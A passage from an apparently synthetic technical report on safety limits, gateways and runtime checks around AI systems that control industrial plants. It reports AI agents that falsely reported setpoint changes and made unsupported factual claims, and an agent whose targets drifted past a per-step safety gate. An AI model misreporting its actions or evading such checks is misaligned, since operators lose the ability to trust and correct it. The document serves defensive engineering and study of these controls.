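The local controls also kept their older rules, and operators can return the data centre to them at any time by leaving AI mode. If the AI system violates a constraint, control switches automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid an abrupt change. This fallback resembles the dosing gateway's, but Gamble and Gao describe no separate device that enforces it.

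Over nine months, the energy needed per unit of cooling went from 12% below its historical level to about 30% below. The advisory system's reduction was larger, at 40%, though the two figures may have different baselines. Gamble and Gao explain that they deliberately confined the AI system to a narrower operating range, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen it as the technology matured.

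One of the operators, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Limits drawn from the previous year's records, like those at the dosing plant, might have blocked this. Operators who hope for such discoveries have a reason to keep their plant's limits easy to change, despite the security risk.

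### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, an AI system operates two valves on a distillation column that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. JSR owned the plant until April 2022, when it sold the business, which became ENEOS Materials. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the substances mixed with it, so the liquid in the column has to stay at a steady level, which a sudden change in the weather can upset. Conventional automation had not kept the level steady. Operators adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, trying to hold the level while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

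The AI system came from Yokogawa, which also made the plant's DCS. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. Since errors on a real column could be dangerous, the software learned on a simulator. Engineers compared its choices with past operating data, and for six months operators reviewed its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.

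The system then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa (2022) reported that the column made only good-quality product during this period. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that no operator took over, but several phoned to ask whether they could stop the AI system because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators who can't tell whether an unexpected move is clever or faulty are a weak safeguard, so the plant's other protection mattered.

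The DCS kept running the process with its alarms and interlocks active, alongside emergency shutdown equipment. Rule-based limits restricted what the AI system could do, and operators could switch it off. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier."

ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it had kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and had cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control. The 40% is a share of the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving for the whole column may be smaller. In 2026, Sakura said at Yokogawa's own conference that the system had been in routine production for more than four years without problems related to the model. Yokogawa also sponsored Control Global's coverage of the conference.

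The plant's four-year record covers more than one version of the model, so the version tested for 35 days did not run the whole time. Yokogawa wrote in 2023 that the same model had stayed in use after changes to the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But a later account with the plant's staff describes a new, more stable version that started up after a shutdown in April 2022. Both accounts can be true if there were two shutdowns.

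### Valve positions instead of setpoints

Yokogawa distinguishes AI systems that suggest setpoints to operators, systems that enter setpoints into existing control loops, and systems that set outputs directly, such as a valve opening. The Yokkaichi system sets outputs directly, with no PID loop underneath to correct its mistakes. Limits like those a gateway applies to setpoints would do much less good there.

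An invented example shows the difference. A vessel holds 20 cubic metres when full and should stay half full. Liquid flows in at 30 cubic metres an hour. The outflow is proportional to the opening of the outlet valve and equals the inflow when the valve is 50% open. A gateway lets the AI system choose any opening from 45% to 55%, so it passes a command to open the valve to 55%. The AI system sends no other commands. The outflow rises to 33 cubic metres an hour, so the level falls by 15 percentage points an hour and the vessel is empty after 3 hours and 20 minutes.

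If the AI system could change only the level setpoint, and only between 45% and 55%, its worst choice would leave the vessel 45% full, because the PLC would adjust the valve to hold that level.

When an AI system moves valves, the plant therefore has to limit the result, such as the level in a vessel. The Yokkaichi model is meant to keep the level within 5% of its target, and the staff hope to reach 2%. In the hypothetical vessel, a level switch could disconnect the AI system when the level goes below 45% or above 55%. The switch would act after 20 minutes, three hours before the vessel ran dry.

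Disconnecting the AI system only helps if something else can take over. The plant's staff say they can stop it and return to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant that someone adjusted them every 15 minutes, or 96 times a day. Operators who joined after 2022 may have had little practice at this. The plant would benefit from running the column by hand from time to time, although each such day uses extra steam.

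### From one column to a standard function

Yokogawa has since extended the method to larger processes. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated AI agents control acid gas removal, which uses an amine solution and steam. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, with far fewer manual interventions, though a detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa again trained the agents on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. It connected them to the plant's DCS to use the safety functions already there. The announcement doesn't specify which functions or how often they have had to act.

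Limits on each agent may not account for their combined effect, as with the laser channels in the trapped-ion experiment. If one agent reduces the flow of amine while another reduces the steam that cleans the amine for reuse, too much acid gas might remain in the product. A gas analyser at the outlet, connected to the safety system, would detect this even if coordination between the agents failed.

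Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of its DCS, on sale from 19 November 2026, with AI functions as standard. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) reports that the AI control function runs inside the DCS, in the field control station, which also runs the ordinary control loops. Operators follow it on their usual screens, as they would a PID loop. Le Fil IA is a news site whose articles AI agents write and publish without human review, so its report needs confirmation from Yokogawa's manuals.

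If the AI runs on the controller itself, there is no place to install a gateway between them. One advantage is that the plant no longer needs a permanent connection to an outside AI host that an intruder could take over. But the AI function and the controller's own limits now share a processor, a supplier and probably an engineering workstation, so one bad update could affect both. Only protections with their own sensors and their own way of stopping the process, such as an SIS or the relay on the steam-heated tank, remain independent.

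### The dry-room plant's write path

In *Narrow and Deep*, agents changed setpoints on a Korean air-handling plant, and the PLC's loops controlled the equipment to meet them. The software safety layer rejected 25 of the agents' 61 commands, mostly for naming the wrong setpoint, but the agents still reached their target in 12 of the 14 live runs.

In eight of those runs, the agent had to make the air slightly more humid. It succeeded every time, between 15 and 21 minutes after its first accepted command. In the other six, it had to warm the test chamber, and four succeeded in about an hour. The remaining two started with the chamber still warm from other experiments. One was the run in which the agent sent no commands for three hours, and the other ended after 41 minutes because of repeated refusals.

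Strict limits therefore did not stop the agents from doing useful work, a common worry about such limits. However, the tasks were modest, and the researchers had sized them to suit the plant. The target in the temperature task was a rise of 0.6 °C, and any rise above 0.3 °C counted as a success. The cumulative limit allowed only about 0.5 °C, so an agent that aimed for the full rise was likely to reach the limit.

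The layer also caps the change per hour and requires a wait between changes. It checks for recent human commands so that an agent doesn't undo an operator's correction, but the 14 runs did not test this check because no human sent the plant a command during them.

Besides falsely reporting setpoint changes, the agents made other claims that their data did not support. With GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, 24% to 68% of the factual claims in a run had no support in the data the agent had just received. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 4% to 19%.

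All the limits are implemented in code, and *Narrow and Deep* describes no separate hardware to enforce them. Operators can also change setpoints through the plant's supervisory software or a web page on a server beside the plant. The same server records the readings and hosts the AI assistant, so an intruder on it might be able to reach both the operators' controls and the evidence of what happened. In one past incident at the plant, a series of setpoint changes came from outside the agent's server, so the agent's safety layer could not have checked them.

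### What Siemens and Phaidra sell

Some vendors now offer checks of this kind as products. Siemens' *Industrial Artificial Intelligence Orchestration Layer* describes software that checks every suggestion from an AI system against the state of the machine, its interlocks, permissions and the plant's rules before anything reaches a PLC. Siemens also claims that the layer resolves conflicts between AI systems, which the dosing gateway cannot do. The plant tries each new version of a model on a simulated installation before using it.

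Siemens calls this orchestration layer a gateway, but its page lists only software functions and gives no test results. In the detailed design, language models in the cloud connect to the plant through a server in WinCC OA, Siemens' SCADA platform. An intruder who took over that platform might have access similar to that of the AI model in Booz Allen's laboratory, which reached 14 devices through one SCADA gateway. The extent of that access would depend on whether the orchestration layer's checks still worked, and Siemens does not explain how it separates them from the platform.

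Phaidra's *Virtual plant operator technology* (2024) describes the checks around an AI system that controls data centres and other industrial sites. Phaidra's own infrastructure checks that each setpoint is within its allowed range and that the sensor data are neither stale nor drifting, and it monitors the connection with a heartbeat. The site's local controls separately monitor limits on quantities such as temperature and pressure, and an operator can switch the AI system off. Control returns to the local system if a sensor drifts, the connection fails, the limits are misconfigured or Phaidra detects a cyberattack.

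The last of those conditions protects only against attacks that Phaidra detects. An intruder who sends plausible setpoints under the AI system's own identity may go undetected. The local limits would still apply to those setpoints, as long as the intruder cannot change the limits.

Like Google, Phaidra starts with tight limits and loosens them as operators gain confidence. Good experience shows only that the system works within the old limits, so before widening them, engineers should go back to the hazard study and check that the new range is safe even if the AI system chooses the worst value in it. Phaidra also expects facilities to need less "over-redundancy" as control improves. Having fewer spare chillers may be a sensible saving, but removing independent protections would follow the same reasoning that led AECL to leave the hardware interlocks out of the Therac-25.

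### Where the limits run

| System | Software outside the controllers | The plant's control system | Separate protective hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Confidence estimate and operators' constraints, in the cloud | Second set of constraints, older rules as a fallback | None described |
| ENEOS Materials' column | Possibly the rule-based limits, whose location is unclear | DCS alarms and interlocks | Existing safety instrumentation and emergency shutdown |
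| Fadhili gas plant | None described | Existing safety functions | None described |
| Korean dry-room plant | Safety layer in the only write path open to the agent | The PLC's own automatic logic | None described |
| Siemens' layer | Checks on machine state, permissions and plant rules | Existing interlocks | None described |
| Phaidra's system | Setpoint ranges, data checks and heartbeat | Local limits and fallback | None described |

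None of these descriptions includes a device that sits between the AI system and the controller and holds its limits in hardware or protected firmware. A large gas plant will certainly have a safety system, even if a press release doesn't mention it, but that system was there before the AI and does not check setpoints.

### The case for doing without a new device

Control engineers have a good argument that plants don't need a hardware gateway. A distributed control system (DCS) can already restrict setpoints and outputs, limit how fast they change, and fall back to another mode if a host computer stops communicating. A safety instrumented system (SIS) can also shut down the process regardless of what the DCS does. The staff at Yokkaichi gave this as their reason for not worrying about the AI system. A gateway would duplicate the DCS limits and give the plant another device to configure,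 update and secure.

A distributed control system (DCS) has always had to handle operators' typing errors and poor setpoints from optimisation software. If its limits are adequate for those, a wrong value from an AI system is no harder to reject.

The four years at Yokkaichi are only weak evidence for this view. If failures occur at random, a column that runs for four years without one could still have a true failure rate of up to 0.75 a year, at 95% confidence. The published accounts also don't give the number of times that the rule-based limits stopped the AI system or the interlocks acted. If this never happened, the AI system has behaved well but the protection remains untested, whereas if it happened once a month, the protection works but the AI system depends on it.

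The usual reply is that an attacker can undo this independence. The DCS limits and the SIS are independent of the AI system only if nobody can change them from the AI host, or from a computer an intruder can reach from there. Suppose a plant like the one at Yokkaichi has some limits on the AI host, more in the DCS, and an SIS behind both.

| What the intruder controls | Limits on the AI host | DCS limits and interlocks | SIS |
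|---|---|---|---|
| AI host whose account can write only to the two valves | Lost | Hold | Holds |
| AI host whose account can also change DCS limits | Lost | Lost | Holds |
| Workstation that programs only the DCS | Bypassed | Lost | Holds |
| Workstation that programs both the DCS and the SIS | Bypassed | Lost | Lost, if the SIS accepts new programs |

The last row resembles what happened in the Triton attack. The second row concerns credentials. An engineer in a hurry to connect an AI system may give it an existing account with broad permissions because that works the first time.

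A hardware gateway makes a difference only in the second row. It would pass only commands for two valves, so the intruder could not use the account's other permissions. In the first row it repeats what the DCS already does, and in the last two the intruder does not go through it. A separate workstation for the SIS, with the SIS key switch locked, protects against the attack in the last row better than any gateway could.

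The plant can also fix the problem in the second row by limiting the account's permissions to the two valves, which costs almost nothing and is the better first step wherever the DCS supports it. But the fix lasts only until somebody widens the permissions again, perhaps to add a third valve, and many older controllers cannot restrict an account at all. A gateway is easiest to justify at a plant that has such controllers, or where an outside company administers the AI host and the plant cannot check what that company's staff can do.

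Engineers can find out which row describes their plant. During a shutdown, they can log in with the AI system's account and try to raise a DCS limit, write to a valve the AI system does not use, and open a connection to the workstation that programs the SIS. All three attempts should fail.

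## What fixed limits miss: two experiments of 2026

A gateway that nobody can alter or bypass can still pass a harmful command, because a setpoint that is safe at one moment may be dangerous at another. For example, some machines have a light curtain, a set of light beams that detects a person reaching towards the moving parts. "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" is an ordinary command while the beams are clear, but if somebody's arm is in the way, the only safe speed is zero. The commanded speed is well within the machine's range in both cases.

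*The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026) uses this example to prove that some checks cannot work, however well designed.

### Why a check on the command alone must sometimes fail

A check that receives only the text of the command gets the same input whether the beams are clear or an arm is in the way. If it follows fixed rules, it gives the same answer in both cases. The command should be allowed when the beams are clear and denied when an arm is in the way, so the check gets exactly one of the two cases right.

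Guessing doesn't help. If the check allows the command with probability q, it is right with probability q when the beams are clear and 1 − q when they aren't. The expected number of right answers across the two cases is q + (1 − q) = 1, whatever q is.

The proof also applies to a gateway that receives only setpoints. A gateway with rate and cumulative limits also takes earlier commands into account, but two plants can receive identical commands at identical times and still be in different conditions. Without readings from the plants, the gateway has to treat them alike.

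A fixed limit can still block every harmful setpoint if it passes only those that are safe in every condition of the plant. Its only mistakes are then unnecessary refusals. How much this restricts the plant depends on how much the safe range changes. Suppose the steam-heated tank can safely run at 65 °C when full but only at 62 °C when nearly empty. A fixed limit of 62 °C is safe in both conditions, but it keeps the full tank three degrees below its safe maximum. For the machine with the light curtain, the only speed that is safe in both conditions is zero, so a fixed limit that prevented every injury would also prevent the machine from running. The dosing plant's analogue clamp is between these two cases, since it permits a higher concentration whenever the flow of water falls.

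### Fifteen pairs and four language models

Taukoor and colleagues then tested whether language models could make these decisions once they had the missing information. They wrote 15 pairs of cases, each with one command and two conditions that call for opposite answers. The cases come from a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when the tank is at 40 °C but not at 92 °C. In 12 of the pairs, only one reading differs.

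Each model judged every case with the command alone, then with the plant's rules, and finally with the rules and current readings. The researchers asked each question five times and took the most frequent answer. A pair counted only if the model got both cases right.

| Model | Command alone | With rules | With rules and readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
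| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The three single successes without readings were luck. The model had received the same text twice and happened to answer differently.

Ordinary accuracy scores would have hidden this. Given only the command, the larger Mistral model refused everything and the smaller one allowed everything. The larger model scored almost twice as high only because 33 of the 50 test cases were unsafe and 17 were safe. A plant that judges a gateway by the share of dangerous commands it refuses could make the same mistake, so it should also count the safe commands that the gateway refuses.

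Even with the readings, Llama still refused 94% of the cases and solved no pairs. A short program that applied the rules directly solved all 15, but the same rules had defined the right answers, so this shows only that the rules and readings contain enough information to find them.

The results also support simple range limits. Another part of the test had 35 commands with values outside the permitted range. The smaller Mistral model refused 8 of these without the rules and 32 with them. A gateway that only compares each value with its limit would have refused all 35, so there is no reason to use a language model for this check.

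The test is small. Taukoor and colleagues wrote the commands and all the rules except the filling station's, which come from a real PLC program. The readings were always complete, current and clearly labelled, and nobody sent the commands to any equipment. The models are small by the standards of 2026. A stronger one might solve all 15 pairs with the readings, but the proof shows that no model can reliably solve them without the readings.

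Taukoor and colleagues recommend that the final check use validated readings, and that designers prevent the plant from changing between the check and the action in ways that would make the decision wrong. They also recommend keeping the controller's independent interlocks. For example, a person may reach into the machine ten seconds after the gateway has correctly approved 100 rpm. No new command arrives, so the gateway has nothing to check, and the light curtain itself has to stop the motor.

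### A gate that simulates the next 30 minutes

A more advanced check predicts a setpoint's effects. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes one built for a simulated distillation column that separates two liquids. The more volatile liquid should make up 99% of the top product and only 1% of the bottom product. The two purities are hard to control separately because almost any adjustment affects both.

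An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model with published weights, proposes a target for each purity every five minutes. A simple program rejects impossible values, such as a top target below the bottom one. Accepted targets pass through a rate limiter to an ordinary controller. This controller adjusts the liquid returned to the top of the column and the vapour boiled up from the bottom, so the agent never operates a valve.

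Before a proposal takes effect, the gate copies the state of the simulated column and runs the copy 30 minutes ahead with the proposed targets, assuming the feed does not change. It compares the result with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and actuator range. If the copy breaks any of them, the gate blocks the proposal and keeps the last targets it accepted. If it has not yet accepted any, the run ends.

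Rosenthal compared four configurations:

| Configuration | Source of the targets | Controller that pursues them |
|---|---|---|
| PID only | Fixed | PID loops |
| Predictive control | Fixed | Linear predictive controller |
| Agent | Language model | The same predictive controller |
| Agent with gate | Language model, subject to the gate | The same predictive controller |

A predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the process to plan several moves ahead, and replans as new readings arrive. A linear one assumes effects are proportional to their causes, which is roughly true only near the conditions its engineers chose. The last three configurations share a controller, so any difference between them comes from the agent or the gate.

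The score is the deviation from the specified purities, added up over time. Rosenthal mostly compared the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of runs stay below, because it shows how bad the bad runs are.

The agent without the gate had a lower error than predictive control alone when the column started far from its specification (58.55 against 162.08). It did much worse when the column was already on specification and the feed changed. Its error was then 3.90 against 0.38, about ten times as large, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is 16 times. Rosenthal concludes that plants should leave routine regulation to predictive control and use a gated agent only where the targets need replanning.

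The advice against using the agent for routine regulation has stronger support. A second language model, Nemotron-3-Super, also did worse than predictive control at this task, though only by a factor of 1.7 to 2. When Rosenthal put the DeepSeek agent above the PID loops, the combination did worse than the same loops with fixed targets in all four disturbance tests. The agent's advantage from a distant start is less certain. About 416 of its 800 runs in that test broke down, as did 767 of Nemotron's 800, so the result may depend heavily on which runs survived. The competing controller was also linear, with fixed tuning, and a nonlinear one might have done as well as the agent.

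### Permitted steps that end badly

The gate's most impressive result came at one operating point, when the feed flow jumped by 20%. In six of ten runs without the gate, the agent changed its target to match the bottom product as it became less pure, as though the disturbed state were the new specification. The controller then steered the column toward the worse target, and the product deteriorated further. In one case the bottom product was heading for 69% of the volatile liquid instead of 1%. The gate cut the 95th-percentile error at this operating point from 11.46 to 0.774 and the median error from 6.40 to 0.486.

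But the gate did not stop the drift from starting. The early proposals were well within all nine limits, because each would have been harmless if the agent had then left the target alone. The harm came from the series of changes, and the gate checked each change separately.

In an invented example, the limit for the bottom product is 3% and the specification is 1%. A disturbance keeps the product 0.3 percentage points above whatever target the agent sets, and the agent always adopts the current value as its next target. The product starts at 1.3%, so the agent proposes 1.3%. The gate predicts 1.6% and accepts. The agent then proposes 1.6, 1.9, 2.2 and 2.5%, and the gate accepts each one because the prediction never exceeds 2.8%. It blocks the sixth proposal, 2.8%, because the prediction is now 3.1%. The gate keeps the last accepted target, 2.5%, and the product stays at 2.8%, almost three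 times the specification.

Rosenthal writes that the gate "contains; it does not recover." None of the runs he examined returned to the specification within the hour, with or without the gate.

A crude limit would do better in the invented example. If the gateway refused any target above 1.5%, it would stop the agent at its second change. A limit on the total change from the specification, like the cumulative limit at the Korean dry-room plant, would also work. But an agent confined to a narrow band may not be able to replan the targets when the column starts far from specification, which was the only task where the agent seemed to help.

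The fallback could also be a fixed default, like the 100 mg/L at the dosing plant, which cannot drift. But the column may not tolerate a sudden return to it. In an earlier set of runs, the gate blocked seven of the agent's attempts to return to the specification because the simulation predicted they would break a limit. A gradual return would probably be safer, though Rosenthal did not test one.

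The easiest remedy was to add a line to the agent's instructions telling it to hold the specification. This reduced the failures from six in ten to none, and the median error to 0.126, lower than with the gate. Plants should make such corrections. But Rosenthal could write the line only after discovering the misunderstanding, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone having diagnosed the cause. The line would also do nothing against an intruder who sends targets in the agent's place.

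### What the 590 blocks were for

In a larger series of 200 gated runs, the gate examined 1,839 proposals and blocked 590. Rosenthal attributes 534 of the blocks to a badly placed limit, yet also counts 318 as corrections of harmful proposals. The two figures overlap because he sorted the same 590 blocks in two ways:

| Sorted by | Kind of block | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The limit that caused it | Top product purer than 99% | 534 |
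| | Any other limit | 56 |
| Its effect | Replaced the agent's targets with different ones | 318 |
| | Replaced the specification with itself | 221 |
| | Ended the run, as there was nothing to fall back on | 51 |

Only 56 blocks had any other cause, so at least 262 of the 318 corrections came from the purity limit.

The gate's upper limit for the top product was 99%, the same as the specification. After most of the feed changes, the ordinary controller settled between 0.0036 and 0.063 percentage points above 99%, so the simulation predicted a violation for almost any target, including the specification itself. In three of the five test conditions at the normal operating point, the gate accepted the first proposal of each run, which was the specification, and blocked the other 11, so the agent had no further influence on the column.

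This improved the results because the agent's targets were worse than the specification. After a 20% drop in feed, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. The corrections therefore did help, although "harmful" here means a less accurate product, not a danger to anyone. But they don't show that the gate can distinguish good proposals from bad ones, since it blocked the specification 221 times for the same reason. Disconnecting the agent would have had much the same effect. Rosenthal also describes all 318 corrections as restoring the specification, which doesn't seem to fit the 47 blocks in the drifting runs, where the fallback had moved.

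At another operating point, where the agent behaved well, the badly placed limit stopped all 50 runs. In each run, the agent first proposed the specification. The simulation predicted that the top product would be 0.048 percentage points too pure after six seconds, and the run ended because there was no earlier target to fall back on. In a real plant, operators would soon look for a way to switch such a gate off.

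Rosenthal suggests setting the specification slightly below the limit, but has not tested this. A target of 98.9% would leave a margin of 0.1 percentage points, more than the largest excess he measured. Alternatively, engineers could ask whether the safety limits need to exclude a product that is slightly too pure.

Rosenthal also reports that the gate detected 100% of violations, but he cautions that this means little because the same simulation determined both what to block and what counted as a violation. The figure excludes the drifting targets, which passed the gate and did harm. His evidence comes from one simulated column, but he published his predictions in advance and reported the ones that failed.

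### Simplex and runtime assurance

Rosenthal's gate belongs to a line of research that goes back to at least the 1990s. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found better setpoints for a plant and proved them on a pilot line. The plant never adopted them because the technician who had written the PLC programs had left, and the last attempt to modify the code had brought the process down.

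Simplex is an architecture originally meant for safely upgrading feedback control and radar systems while they were running. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the process most of the time. A simpler, trusted controller stands by, and a decision module switches to it when the complex one is about to take the process outside the region the simple one can handle. Engineers need to verify only the simple controller and the decision module, however often they change the complex one.

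Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls this using simplicity to control complexity. One example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify what the patient will do, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Another is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a simpler one based on the older 747. While the sophisticated one is in control, the plane should stay within the conditions that the simpler one can handle. Sha's rule is that a command of unknown quality may run if the resulting state is still within the stability margin. The complex part must also be unable to corrupt the simple one.

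Such arrangements belong to a wider class called run time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Whatever the reason for the dive, the system needed only a simple manoeuvre that would save the aircraft and a way to calculate the last moment to begin it.

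That moment comes before the system breaks any limit, as with the tank that is heating quickly at 88 °C. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall but is past saving. A car at speed v that can brake at a rate a needs a distance of at least

d = v² ÷ (2a)

A car at 100 miles an hour (44.7 metres a second), braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 125 metres to stop. A check on position alone would detect no violation until the car reached the wall.

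A forecast can prove lasting safety if it simulates a recovery and shows that it ends in a condition already known to be safe. Rosenthal's gate simulates the proposed targets instead, so passing it shows that they cause no violation for 30 minutes, but not that the column could still return to its specification afterwards. A stricter gate could simulate five minutes on the new targets followed by a gradual return to the specification, and reject the proposal if the return failed. It would still allow some drift, but if the simulation was accurate, only as much as the column could recover from.

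Later work has made the approach easier to use. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) uses checks while the system runs instead of requiring advance proof that the backup controller is safe, so even a neural network can serve as the backup. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for controlling systems with learned components. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes language-model agents that propose responses to plant faults. A simulation and mostly rule-based checks test each proposed response, and the safety system takes over if there is no safe plan in time.

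### What a richer check depends on

The gate in Rosenthal's experiment copied all 82 of the simulated column's state variables exactly. These describe the composition and amount of liquid at each stage. A real column has instruments for only some of them, and the gate would have to estimate the rest. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it, and that longer forecasts can be more sensitive to noise. The gate also assumes that the feed stays constant, so its forecast can be wrong even if the model is perfect.

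If a gateway relies on sensor readings, an intruder can get a dangerous command through by falsifying them, without tampering with the gateway itself. For example, the intruder could report that a light curtain is clear when an arm is in the way. A gateway that checks only the command doesn't have this weakness.

A richer check also needs more code and more upkeep. Comparing a number with 65 takes one simple circuit, and 65 may remain the right limit for years. A simulation needs a program to solve its equations, and someone has to correct the model whenever the plant changes, for example as deposits build up in a heat exchanger. Frequent corrections make it hard to keep the model behind a locked key switch.

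Some researchers have nevertheless put this kind of check in hardware. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009) did so because Simplex in software remained exposed to faults in the operating system and the processor. They applied their design to a pacemaker. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) extended the idea to protect against intruders. Their trusted controller and decision module run on a separate FPGA, which is meant to keep the equipment safe even if malware controls the main computer. They suggest that a final version could use an FPGA that nobody can rewrite. But they tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end, which is far simpler than a distillation column. They also assume that updates are rare and carried out on site by trusted engineers.

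Engineers can sometimes do the difficult calculation in advance and put only the result in hardware. The steam-heated tank needed a 3 °C margin because its second valve takes half a minute to close and leftover steam adds 2 °C, but that figure assumed warming of 2 °C a minute. At temperature T and warming by r degrees a minute, the tank stays below 90 °C after a trip only if

T + 0.5r + 2 < 90

At 6 °C a minute, the valve must start to close before 85 °C instead of 87 °C. A small circuit with its own thermometer could apply this rule. Hobbs and colleagues note that such precomputed regions are usually smaller than the true safe region and become very hard to find for complex systems. A column with 82 variables is unlikely to have a rule this short.

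Many conditional rules are simpler still. In the 12 pairs where Taukoor and colleagues changed only one reading, seven of the readings are yes-or-no signals, such as whether a door is locked. The other five are a weight, a temperature, a door position and two tank levels, and a threshold switch could detect each of them. A plant could wire all 12 conditions directly to the equipment. Software is necessary when a rule depends on many readings or changes with the product.

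### Combining the checks

A plant can divide the work according to how much each rule needs to know. For the tank, suppose that the heating coil is exposed when the liquid is low:

| Protection | Rule | What it relies on | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the gateway's hardware | Refuse any setpoint above 65 °C | The command | Another route to the PLC, or misuse of the key |
| Check in software | Refuse any increase while the tank is less than a third full | The command and a level reading | A false reading, a programming error or an intruder |
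| Safety relay | Shut off the steam at 90 °C | Its own thermal switches | A hidden fault or tampering at the panel |

The software should be able to refuse commands that the hardware would pass, but not to override a hardware refusal. This requires the two checks to be in series, with the hardware last. An intruder who takes over the software can then raise the setpoint at the wrong moment, but not above 65 °C. If the software can raise the hardware limit when conditions seem favourable, an intruder needs to defeat only the software.

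A software check that works well can still weaken the plant's protection if managers come to rely on it. Suppose the plant's old product spoils at 75 °C and the hardware limit is 65 °C. A new product sometimes needs 72 °C, so engineers raise the limit to 80 °C, because the software already refuses high temperatures for the old product. An intruder who disables the software can now ruin a batch through the gateway, which was impossible under the old limit. The engineers should set the hardware limit as if the software check did not exist. If no single limit suits both products, someone can turn the key when the plant changes from one to the other.
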